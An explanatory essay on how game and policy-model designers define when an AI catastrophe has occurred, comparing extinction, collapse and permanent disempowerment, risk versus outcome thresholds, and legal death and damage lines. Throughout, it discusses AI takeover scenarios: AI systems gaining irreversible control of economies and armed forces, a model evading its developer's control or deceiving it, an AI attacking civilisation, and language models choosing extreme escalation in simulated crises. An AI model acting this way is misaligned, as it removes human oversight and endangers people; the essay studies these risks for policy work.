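# Deciding when an AI catastrophe has occurred in a game or policy model

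## What a catastrophe rule does in a game or policy model

Researchers and governments use games and models to study how artificial intelligence could lead to disaster and which policies might prevent it. In some games, people sit around a table and play ministers and chief executives. Models may use equations or computer simulations of thousands of possible futures. Every such game or model needs a catastrophe rule, which is the full procedure for deciding which endings count as a catastrophe. The rule applies to one run at a time. A run is one playing of a game or one execution of a model, from the starting conditions to the end.

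In an invented game, four players act as two governments and two AI companies over ten turns, each representing a year. Each turn, they hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems work faster and the other side is doing the same. By the last turn, AI systems direct the economy and command the armed forces. Nobody has died, and incomes have risen. One player says everyone has lost because no government could now take back the control it gave away. Another thinks this is the best ending she has seen. The facilitator finds the rule "the game ends if AI causes a catastrophe", but it doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't define "catastrophe".

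*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models the same situation in an economy with transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people do. Growiec and Prettner expect such AI to take over key decisions, partly because firms that keep slow human decision-makers lose out to competitors that don't. The AI need not be hostile for this to happen, and they expect the takeover to be irreversible. But a takeover is not in itself a catastrophe in their scheme. In their best scenario, "cornucopia", a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for human benefit. Their bad scenarios include human extinction, either right after the takeover or later. The last turn of the invented game is consistent with both the good and the bad scenarios, so the two players may agree on everything that has happened in the game and still disagree about what the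 AI systems will do next.

The pessimist also has an argument that doesn't depend on anybody dying later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose any meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, as a separate outcome from extinction. On that view, a catastrophe may have occurred even if nobody has died.

Real games can also end without making it clear whether the players lost. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) gives the final state of a game between the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, but people are mostly content thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. Newspaper sources confirm that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks),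 but their confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%.

### Ending a run, scoring it and counting failures

The most obvious use of a catastrophe rule is to stop play. This is easy with extinction, because no humans are left to make a move, but harder with other endings. If the designer of the invented game stops it as soon as AI systems command the armed forces, the players never find out whether a government could have taken command back. If she lets the game continue, she has to choose a later point to end it.

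Scoring is a separate job, since a score can record more than whether a run was lost. To score a run, the designer picks state variables, the quantities that a game or model tracks from turn to turn, such as population or the share of key decisions still made by humans. Avin and colleagues added one called "world chaos", a catch-all for global instability. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) recounts how Rivera and colleagues scored escalation over time in simulated crises between nations, which let them compare language models. A score like this becomes part of a catastrophe rule only when someone sets the value at which the run counts as lost.

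A catastrophe rule also determines which runs count as failures. If a researcher runs a model *N* times under one policy and *k* runs meet the rule, the estimated failure rate is *k*/*N*. Suppose two hypothetical policies are each run 1,000 times. Under policy A, 40 runs end in mass death and 10 in a permanent loss of human control without bloodshed. Under policy B, the figures are 20 and 90. If the rule counts only mass death, A fails 4% of the time and B 2%, so B looks safer. If it counts both outcomes, A fails 5% of the time and B 11%, so the recommendation changes from B to A even though the runs are the same.

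Some scenario work doesn't need a catastrophe rule. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four paths for advanced AI and the geopolitical response to it. It uses a tree diagram that leaves out failures, on the assumption that humanity avoids catastrophe at each step. This simplification is sensible for a report that aims to collect research questions, but the tree could not show how often a strategy fails.

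### Four kinds of exercise, and how exact each one's rule must be

How precise a rule needs to be depends on the purpose of the exercise. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook* (2024), from the French armed forces' centre for concepts and doctrine, recommends rigid rules that need no referee for analytical games, which test a concept or a plan. It allows rigid or semi-rigid rules for educational games, and accepts minimal rules, with play mostly by discussion, for games meant to give players experience of deciding together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) repeats advice from 1966 that a designer should give a game one main objective, either giving players experience or giving decision-makers information. Likewise, a catastrophe rule that is precise enough to start a discussion may be too vague to produce a percentage.

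**Tabletop exercises** are facilitated games in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and discuss or resolve their moves. They depend on adjudication, in which a facilitator, a panel or a program decides what the players' actions lead to. Most tabletop exercises about AI are for teaching or exploration. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each of which put fifteen to twenty senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. According to Appleget, Kline and Burks, the main product of an educational game is a better educated player. A vague catastrophe rule does little harm in such a game. It may even help, because much of what players learn comes from arguing about whether they have lost. Avin and colleagues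 end their games with a debrief in which players record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions.

Games meant for exploration need a different kind of rule. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026 across five scenarios, to find out what governments and other institutions would need when advances in AI outpace governance. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. An exploratory rule has to leave room for endings the designer didn't foresee, so a tight numerical threshold can do harm. The facilitator still needs to write down why they called a run lost, or the next group will have nothing to compare its own run with.

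Tabletop exercises are weak at comparing policies, mostly because they are run so few times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one scenario that RAND ran four times, a respectable number for an exercise that needs a roomful of experts. But even a policy that fails half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of producing no catastrophe in four independent runs.

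**Formal models** replace the players with equations and are usually used to make comparisons. Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. Such a model must define the catastrophe as an event with a probability and a loss. Many models express the probability as a hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened already. With a constant hazard rate *h* per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*, so 1% a year comes to about 40% over fifty years. Game theorists write smaller models, in which rival developers choose between careful and careless work, and careless work creates a chance of disaster. People can play these games as well as solve them mathematically. *Humans Are More Diverse*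 (2026) compares human players with language models in idealised AI development races and finds that the language models tend to choose extreme policies.

A formal model is exact only about the catastrophe its author wrote into it, usually extinction. It cannot be used to judge the invented game's last turn unless the author has also put a value on living under AI control.

**Scenario models with random draws**, often called Monte Carlo models, fall between the two. In each run, the computer randomly draws the uncertain facts, such as how fast AI improves or whether a safeguard holds, then simulates a policy and records the outcome. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) uses this set-up, although "policy" there means an AI system's way of choosing actions, not a government policy. Each run draws a possible world and a possible set of human values, and produces a trajectory, the full sequence of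 states and actions. The set-up also includes a set of unacceptable outcomes. If this method is applied to public policy, the failure rate is the share of trajectories that end in that set.

These models can reveal combinations of circumstances that nobody had considered, but people mostly build them to compare policies. That requires a rule exact enough for a program to apply without help. A program cannot check whether "humans have lost meaningful influence" until somebody defines it with state variables and cut-offs. Small ambiguities also matter more than they would in a tabletop game. Telling a 4% failure rate from a 6% one at the usual 95% level takes roughly 900 runs under each policy, which a computer can do easily. But if two careful readers of the rule would classify 2 runs in every 100 differently, their disagreement is as large as the difference between the policies, and more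 runs will not remove it.

**Simulations with language models** are the newest kind. In some, the models are the players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 14-day crisis among eight "nation agents", each a language model playing a country. The agents responded to one another by choosing from 27 preset actions, which ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) compares results as the number of powers, the time horizon and the chance to communicate vary. It does not claim that the models behave as human leaders would. In other simulations, a language model is the judge. The prompt in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) sets up a panel of five imaginary experts, including a venture capitalist and a foresight analyst, who rate scenarios of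 media harm from generative AI for severity, magnitude and plausibility.

Such simulations suit exploration and comparison because a researcher can repeat them far more often than officials would agree to play. Few, though, have yet been run enough times to support a comparison. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports that most self-described analytic wargames its writers reviewed had not adequately quantified statistical significance. It also acknowledges that their own trials, three set-ups with a few runs each, could not distinguish between the competing explanations for nuclear escalation. A language model will return a verdict on any wording of the catastrophe rule, including the useless line in the invented game's rulebook, so a vague rule is easier to miss in a simulation than at a table where people would argue about it.

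### Outcome, risk and capability thresholds

Most catastrophe rules contain a threshold, and in AI policy that word covers three quite different things.

An **outcome threshold** is a level of realised harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities or severe disruption to the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm. A run in which an AI-designed virus kills five million people plainly qualifies. The invented game has too few deaths to qualify but arguably causes enough disruption, though the definition leaves much of that judgement to whoever applies it.

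A **risk threshold** is a probability of a stated harm above which the situation is unacceptable, even if the harm has not happened. In a template from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

A **capability threshold** is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A standard example is the ability to give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Crossing the threshold does not itself harm anyone, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is high. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people can use the model and how well prepared society is.

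Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its 2023 safety framework, used the name "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what a model can do, without specifying the likelihood or severity of harm. A designer who copied those limits into a game as risk thresholds would track the model's capabilities instead of the risk.

Suppose a policy requires strict safeguards from the moment a model can help with biological weapons, and the game's rule declares a catastrophe at that same moment. The safeguards have no time to prevent the catastrophe, so the policy scores the same as doing nothing, and the designer concludes that safeguards don't work.

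Confusing risk with outcome also distorts the numbers. Suppose the estimated probability of a million deaths reaches 10% in each of 1,000 runs. Under a risk threshold of 5%, all 1,000 runs count as failures. Under an outcome threshold of a million deaths, about 100 do if the estimates are accurate. Both counts are correct, but anyone who reads the first as the frequency of mass death overestimates it by a factor of ten.

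A probability threshold also needs to specify the harm it refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes existential catastrophe, can refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate it. Two players who both say "10%" may have different events in mind, so a rule that ends the game when p(doom) passes 10% would create a new dispute between them.

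### Four ways to set off the rule

Designers have four ways to trigger a catastrophe. A run can fail when harm reaches a set level, such as a number of deaths. It can fail when the estimated risk passes a limit, before any harm occurs. It can fail on a random draw against a hazard rate, made by computer or with a die. Or a facilitator, a panel or a language model can rule that the catastrophe has happened. Many exercises combine these methods. For example, Avin and colleagues' facilitators sometimes used a random number generator to help settle the results of players' actions.

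The result of the invented game depends on the rule. Under a rule based on deaths, the players have not lost. A risk limit might have ended the game several turns earlier, when control of the armed forces changed. With a random draw, two groups that made identical moves could get opposite results. If the facilitator made a ruling, the result would depend on which of the two players the facilitator listened to.

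## Choosing which outcomes count: extinction, collapse and loss of human control

Before choosing a trigger, a designer has to choose the endpoints, the final outcomes that the rule counts as catastrophe. The two players in the invented game disagree partly because nobody chose the endpoints for them.

Most lists of endpoints go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he later replaced annihilation with "premature extinction" and specified that the potential was for desirable development. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't mention extinction because an extinct humanity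 has no potential left. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) similarly refers to a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and gives extinction as one example.

A game or model can't use any of these definitions as written. A program can count living people, but it can't measure potential. "Drastically" and "desirable" require judgement, and "permanently" depends on what happens after the run ends.

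### From lost potential to lost expected value

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys ways to define existential catastrophe precisely. One is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which refines the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. Greaves adds "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She broadens the definition beyond the human species because nothing terrible would have happened if humans evolved into a different species that was just as intelligent and sentient.

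That still leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves therefore counts any event that would be nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some views in population ethics deny but Greaves assumes for simplicity.

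A designer then has to decide whether to judge badness by what happened or by the prospects at the time. Judged by what happened (*ex post*), an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Judged by prospects (*ex ante*), it is one if it removes a large fraction of the *expected* value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Let *B* be the expected value before taking the event into account, *A* the expected value given the event, and *X* the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

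*B* − *A* > *α*(*B* − *X*)

where *α* is whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

One of her examples shows how much the choice matters. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and lasts until humans die out, unless somebody overthrows it, which has about a 1% chance of happening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that immediate extinction is worth 0, a free future 100 and a lasting dictatorship 5. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. About 94% of the value has been lost, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether *α* is 50% or 90%.

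Suppose 100 runs of a model all reach this takeover. All 100 count as catastrophes from the moment the regime takes power if we judge them by their prospects, but about 99 do if we judge them by what happened, because on average one run escapes.

The count could even be zero if "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, as some people read it, because a free future is still possible in all 100 runs. Greaves rejects this reading partly for that reason. She also points out that, strictly speaking, hardly anything becomes impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity after it had died out. Ord has considered defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that people living under a locked-in dictatorship will not follow it, so the assumption excludes the scenarios that worry people.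 She concludes that a sensible definition based on potential is equivalent to one based on expected value.

Judging by what happened also has the odd consequence that a trivial act seems to count as an existential catastrophe if it eventually leads to an enormous loss. Helping a stranger across the road, for example, slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a dictator might come to power a century later as a result. This has little effect on a failure rate, because the run is lost either way, but it matters if the modeller wants to know which event in the run was the catastrophe.

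Judging by prospects, however, requires deciding whose probabilities to use. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to defeat it within a lifetime. Only the regime's inner circle knows that AI technology has made it permanent. Greaves's intuition is that if the public then finds out, the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the discovery only revealed it.

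Ordinary conditional probability gives a different answer. Suppose that, before the discovery, people reasonably thought there was a 10% chance that the regime was permanent. On the same invented scale, the expected value of their future was 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. Conditioning on the discovery means keeping only the possible worlds in which people find strong evidence of permanence. The regime is permanent in nearly all of those worlds, so the expected value falls to about 5 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which is based on what the discovery would *cause* in each possible world. Finding evidence doesn't make a weak regime permanent, so the value stays at 90.5. A takeover that does make the regime permanent still counts as a catastrophe, even if nobody outside the inner circle has evidence of it.

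She also considers using objective chances, such as a coin's 50% chance of landing heads. But chances depend on the level of description, such as physics, psychology or politics, and it isn't obvious which level is right. A simulation largely avoids this problem because its author has already set the chance that a regime falls each turn. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator may know about a lock-in while the players don't. If the rule follows the players' beliefs, the game ends when they find out, but if it follows the facilitator's knowledge, they had already lost several turns earlier.

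### Three endpoints and what to track for each

Expected value explains well why an outcome matters, but few designers could calculate it during a game. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki describe three endpoints in terms closer to what a model could track.

| Endpoint | What it means | What a model has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains | The number of people alive, including isolated groups |
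| Irreversible civilisational collapse | Humans may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation | Food, energy, industry, knowledge and institutions, and whether survivors could restore them |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive, possibly in prosperity, but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it | Who can set goals, challenge decisions and replace AI systems in practice |

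Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. They don't combine these quantities into one score, since the three need not share a scale. Agency runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but they offer no way to measure it and no cut-off. They also don't specify how the influence is distributed. In "Secret lock-in", a few humans control everything, so a variable for "human control" could be close to 1 even though almost nobody has any control. A designer who wants that run to count as lost has to track how many people share control, as well as whether the controllers are human.

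Sienicki and Sienicki also provide an identity that shows where a model may be missing existential outcomes. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let *E* mean that the run reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Let *Q* be the probability of avoiding all three if *C* happens. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The product covers existential outcomes that involve a mass catastrophe, and the final term covers the rest, such as a peaceful but permanent transfer of power to AI systems. The identity follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not determine the size of any term. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

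Suppose a researcher runs a model 1,000 times. A mass catastrophe occurs in 100 runs. Humanity recovers in 80 of them and reaches an existential endpoint in the other 20. Of the 900 runs without a mass catastrophe, 45 end in permanent disempowerment. By the identity, the probability of an existential outcome is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.045 = 0.065, or 6.5%. Counting existential outcomes only after mass catastrophes would give 2% and miss 45 of the 65 runs that should count, or 69%.

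The chance of recovery, *Q*, can also mislead when considered alone. If a policy prevents 60 of the 80 recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the 20 unrecoverable ones, 35 catastrophes remain and humanity recovers from 20 of them, so *Q* falls from 80% to 57%. The policy has reduced the number of unrecoverable catastrophes from 20 to 15, but someone who looked only at *Q* would think it had made the world more fragile. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend comparing policies on total risk.

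The split also depends on how the modeller defines *C*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. If every existential outcome is also a catastrophe by definition, the final term is zero, the 45 peaceful runs move into the catastrophe group, and the total is still 6.5%. A modeller who assumes the final term is zero, but counts an outcome as a catastrophe only when millions die, is mixing definitions and leaves the 45 runs out of the total.

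### Should the rule count only extinction?

A designer who wants to avoid arguments about potential and agency can count only extinction. The rule then needs one state variable, the number of living humans, and triggers when that number reaches zero. A program can apply it, and two people reading the same final state will reach the same verdict. Scholars sometimes narrow their scope in the same way. *Extinction of the human species* gives Bostrom's definition, notes that it includes irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", and then covers only scenarios related to extinction.

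Broad definitions also face a political objection. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. They trace Bostrom's version to an ideal of "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under that version, never reaching technological maturity is also an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would class that future with extinction in a nuclear war. In a model of AI policy, such a definition could decide the result in advance. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might count as a catastrophe because of the technology it prevented, however well people lived under it.

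This is a strong objection to Bostrom's wording, but it doesn't establish that extinction is the only endpoint worth counting. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of both extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are good, so their position allows other endpoints described in factual terms. Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, doesn't depend on reaching technological maturity. It does involve some values, because they acknowledge that somebody has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. An extinction-only rule also involves values, because it gives a permanent worldwide tyranny the same score as a free and flourishing world.

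Extinction may also be too rare to be useful for comparing policies. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at RAND argues that wiping out every human would be harder than many people believe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests that there may be few ways to reach an extinction-level outcome, and adds that such scenarios lack narrative clarity because they rest on so many unknowns. If extinction happens in one run in 1,000, a set of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no extinctions, so several very different policies could all score zero.

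One commenter on the forum post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which criticizes RAND's work on the subject, argues that an AI in control of humanity has no need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. A run that stops in 2100 with everyone alive under a hostile AI passes an extinction-only test, even though the AI may kill them later. It is correct not to count a forecast extinction as an extinction, but the failure rate then covers only the years up to 2100, so a designer who reports it should also give that date.

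A broad rule has the advantage of counting outcomes that many people would regard as the end of humanity's hopes, including the 45 peaceful runs in the example, but people will disagree about whether a run meets it. Greaves describes a partial remedy, which is to replace evaluative words with a description of the cases that seem most important in practice. Instead of "meaningful influence", a rule might say that no human institution can replace the AI systems that run the armed forces, the power supply and the courts. Observers are more likely to agree about that. However, the description depends on its author's beliefs about what matters, and people with other beliefs may think it leaves out what is important.

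A model for comparing policies is most useful if it records each outcome separately and reports how many runs reached each one, along with how many reached at least one. A reader who cares only about extinction can use that count, and one who objects to the definition of loss of control can see how many runs met it. Adding the separate counts would count some runs more than once, such as a run in which humans lose control and then die out. A live game still needs one agreed list of outcomes that end it, so that the facilitator knows when to stop.

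### Four endings that divide the definitions

Suppose a run ends with 5,000 people alive, scattered over several continents. This isn't extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that even a population unable to reproduce is not extinct until the last person dies. Whether it is irreversible collapse depends on what the survivors could rebuild. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would need about 1,200 years to reach a billion, so a game that covers the next thirty years cannot show whether they succeed. The designer can count the run as a collapse, leave it unresolved or estimate the chance of recovery, but should choose before anyone plays.

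A strict count of living humans would reach zero even if modified humans or digital minds had replaced *Homo sapiens* gradually, without violence, and were living excellent lives. For Greaves, this need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She even allows that a takeover by AI without feelings need not be one, provided that the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential, but on the stated assumption that humanity's prospects disappear with the species, and they would revise the classification for a scenario in which successors preserve those prospects. Cremer and Kemp report Bostrom's view that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe, in which case a run could fail because humans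 stayed as they are.

The last turn of the invented game is an example of prosperity without control. If the loss of control is permanent, it meets Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment no matter how high incomes rise. By expected value, though, it may do little harm. If life under a benevolent AI is worth 90 on the scale used above, and the AI will almost certainly stay benevolent, only about a tenth of the value is lost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reserves "strict" loss of control for events that are both permanent and extremely damaging, and contrasts it with "bounded" forms that are less absolute. This ending is hard to place in either category because it is permanent but not obviously damaging. The designer has to decide whether human control matters in itself or only because losing it makes a bad future more likely. In the second case, the rule should probably depend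 on how people live and what the AI is likely to do, with control as one piece of evidence.

Finally, an AI might launch an attack that destroys both civilisation and the data centres it runs on. A rule that tests for an "AI takeover" wouldn't trigger, because no AI would be left in charge. Yet almost everyone would call this a catastrophe, and a rule based on what humans have lost would count it as extinction or, if there were survivors who could never rebuild, as irreversible collapse. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" gives a strange result if AI counts as intelligent life, because an AI that killed everyone would end such life only if it also destroyed itself. Under Greaves's added condition of sentience, a surviving AI would prevent that outcome only if it could feel.

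### Why the state at one moment cannot show permanence

Apart from extinction, these endpoints count only if they are permanent, and no list of state variables can establish that. For example, two runs could have the same values for survival, capacity and agency in 2050, with industry collapsed to a tenth of its former level and AI systems in control of what remains. If engineers in only one run have kept manuals, spare parts and a working power station that the AI systems cannot reach, only that run has an obvious way to recover. Adding a variable for the power station would separate these two runs, but the same problem would arise with the next route to recovery that the designer hadn't thought of.

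Many rules could include a hold period, the time a condition must last before it counts as permanent. A longer hold period reduces false findings of permanence but doesn't eliminate them. If a collapsed society has a 1% chance of recovering each year, there is a 37% chance that it won't have recovered after a century, so a 100-year hold period would wrongly label more than a third of such societies as permanently lost. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that an assessment that measures failure to recover by a certain date report only that. A claim of permanence needs a further argument for why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed.

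Greaves's preferred definition requires the damage to be permanent, although she describes a case that counts against this requirement. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could equal that of extinction, even though humanity's later prospects are intact. She admits that the case is unrealistic, and she keeps the requirement because it focuses attention on the cases that worry people in practice, which involve lasting damage.

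Permanence also affects what happens after the rule triggers. If the regime with the 1% escape hatch takes over in turn five and rebels overthrow it in turn eight, Greaves would allow this to be an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", a term that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an equally large change for the better. A model can record both events if the run continues after the first.

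A computer model can make an outcome permanent by including an absorbing state, which is a state that the model's rules provide no way to leave. The program can record a run as lost as soon as it enters that state. But the person who wrote the rules made the state permanent, so runs that end there, however many, are no evidence that a real society couldn't get out.

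## Putting numbers on deaths, damage, time and cause

A program can easily add up deaths and dollars, although no state variable can establish that a loss is permanent. A designer who wants a numerical outcome threshold can borrow one from a law, an AI company's safety policy or a forecasting survey. The lowest of these thresholds is 51 people dead or seriously injured, and the highest short of extinction is about 830 million dead. The designer also has to decide how quickly the harm must happen, whether several smaller events can add up to a catastrophe, and what counts as AI having caused it.

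### Numbers a designer can borrow

The lowest lines come from three American states. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. The act's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property also qualifies. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

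- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same numbers and causal wording, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so of the three laws, only California's is in force so far.

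These acts define a *risk* of catastrophe but don't give a probability at which the risk becomes "material". For an outcome threshold, a designer can use another term in the acts, "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. Read strictly, that covers only harm from a foreseeable risk, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen might not qualify. A designer would probably want to drop the foreseeability condition.

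The designer shouldn't use the whole definition of a critical safety incident to decide when a game ends, though. The definition also covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes a single death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

OpenAI has two thresholds for severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and European rules, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. It doesn't mention injuries, but it presents these figures as one kind of severe harm among others. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher bar for severe harm: either thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy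 (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples.

Other definitions describe disasters on the scale of a society or the whole world. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This definition includes no numbers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses as a global catastrophe. They excluded an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and did not classify events between those levels.

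Forecasters use the highest death thresholds. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, that means more than 830 million deaths. The tournament defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, which is easier to reach in a model than zero. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% in any five-year period, and separately whether an AI failure would be the cause.

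| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Time window | One event or a total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | None | Single incident | Disclosure and incident reporting |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | None | Single incident | Compliance with laws |
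| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | None | Not specified | Deciding which risks need strong safeguards |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | None | Not specified | Deciding which risks need strong safeguards |
| OECD, AI disaster | No number | No number | Short or long | Either | Shared vocabulary for incidents |
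| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | None | Not specified | Marking out a field of study |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* | Several million dead, as an example | None | None | Not specified | Tracing how AI could cause disaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive | None | Five years | Total within the window | Forecasting |
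| Metaculus, catastrophe | Population down by at least 10% | None | Five years | Net total within the window | Forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | None | By a stated date | Final state | Forecasting |

The definitions differ in how they treat injuries, which the table does not show. Under the state laws, 51 serious injuries have the same effect as 51 deaths, and none of the acts defines "serious injury" in its list of terms. In *On Defining "Killer AI"*, Summers and Coronado propose a framework that treats injuries as less severe than deaths because people can recover from them. A designer who agrees could, for example, count ten serious injuries as one death, but this threshold would differ from the legal one.

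### Why the legal lines are so low

A tenth of the world's population is roughly 17 million times as many people as 50. Lawmakers and forecasters wrote their definitions for different purposes, so the gap doesn't mean that they disagree about how bad a disaster has to be.

The state laws use their thresholds to decide what AI developers must assess, publish and report. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, the limit will be 72 hours. A legislature can reasonably prefer to set the threshold too low and cause some companies unnecessary paperwork, because with a threshold that's too high, regulators could hear nothing about a dangerous model until it had killed thousands of people.

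Forecasters want a death threshold that separates a global catastrophe from the disasters that happen anyway. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, as did the 1918 influenza pandemic by common estimates, so neither would reach a 10% threshold. A high threshold also makes a question easier to settle afterwards, because population statistics would show a loss of that size even if many records were missing.

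OpenAI's stricter definition falls between these purposes. The *Preparedness Framework* says the company set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, while its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two documents' definitions of catastrophic risk may differ. A designer who writes "OpenAI's definition of catastrophe" in a rulebook therefore has to specify which document it comes from, since the choice changes the death threshold by a factor of at least about 20.

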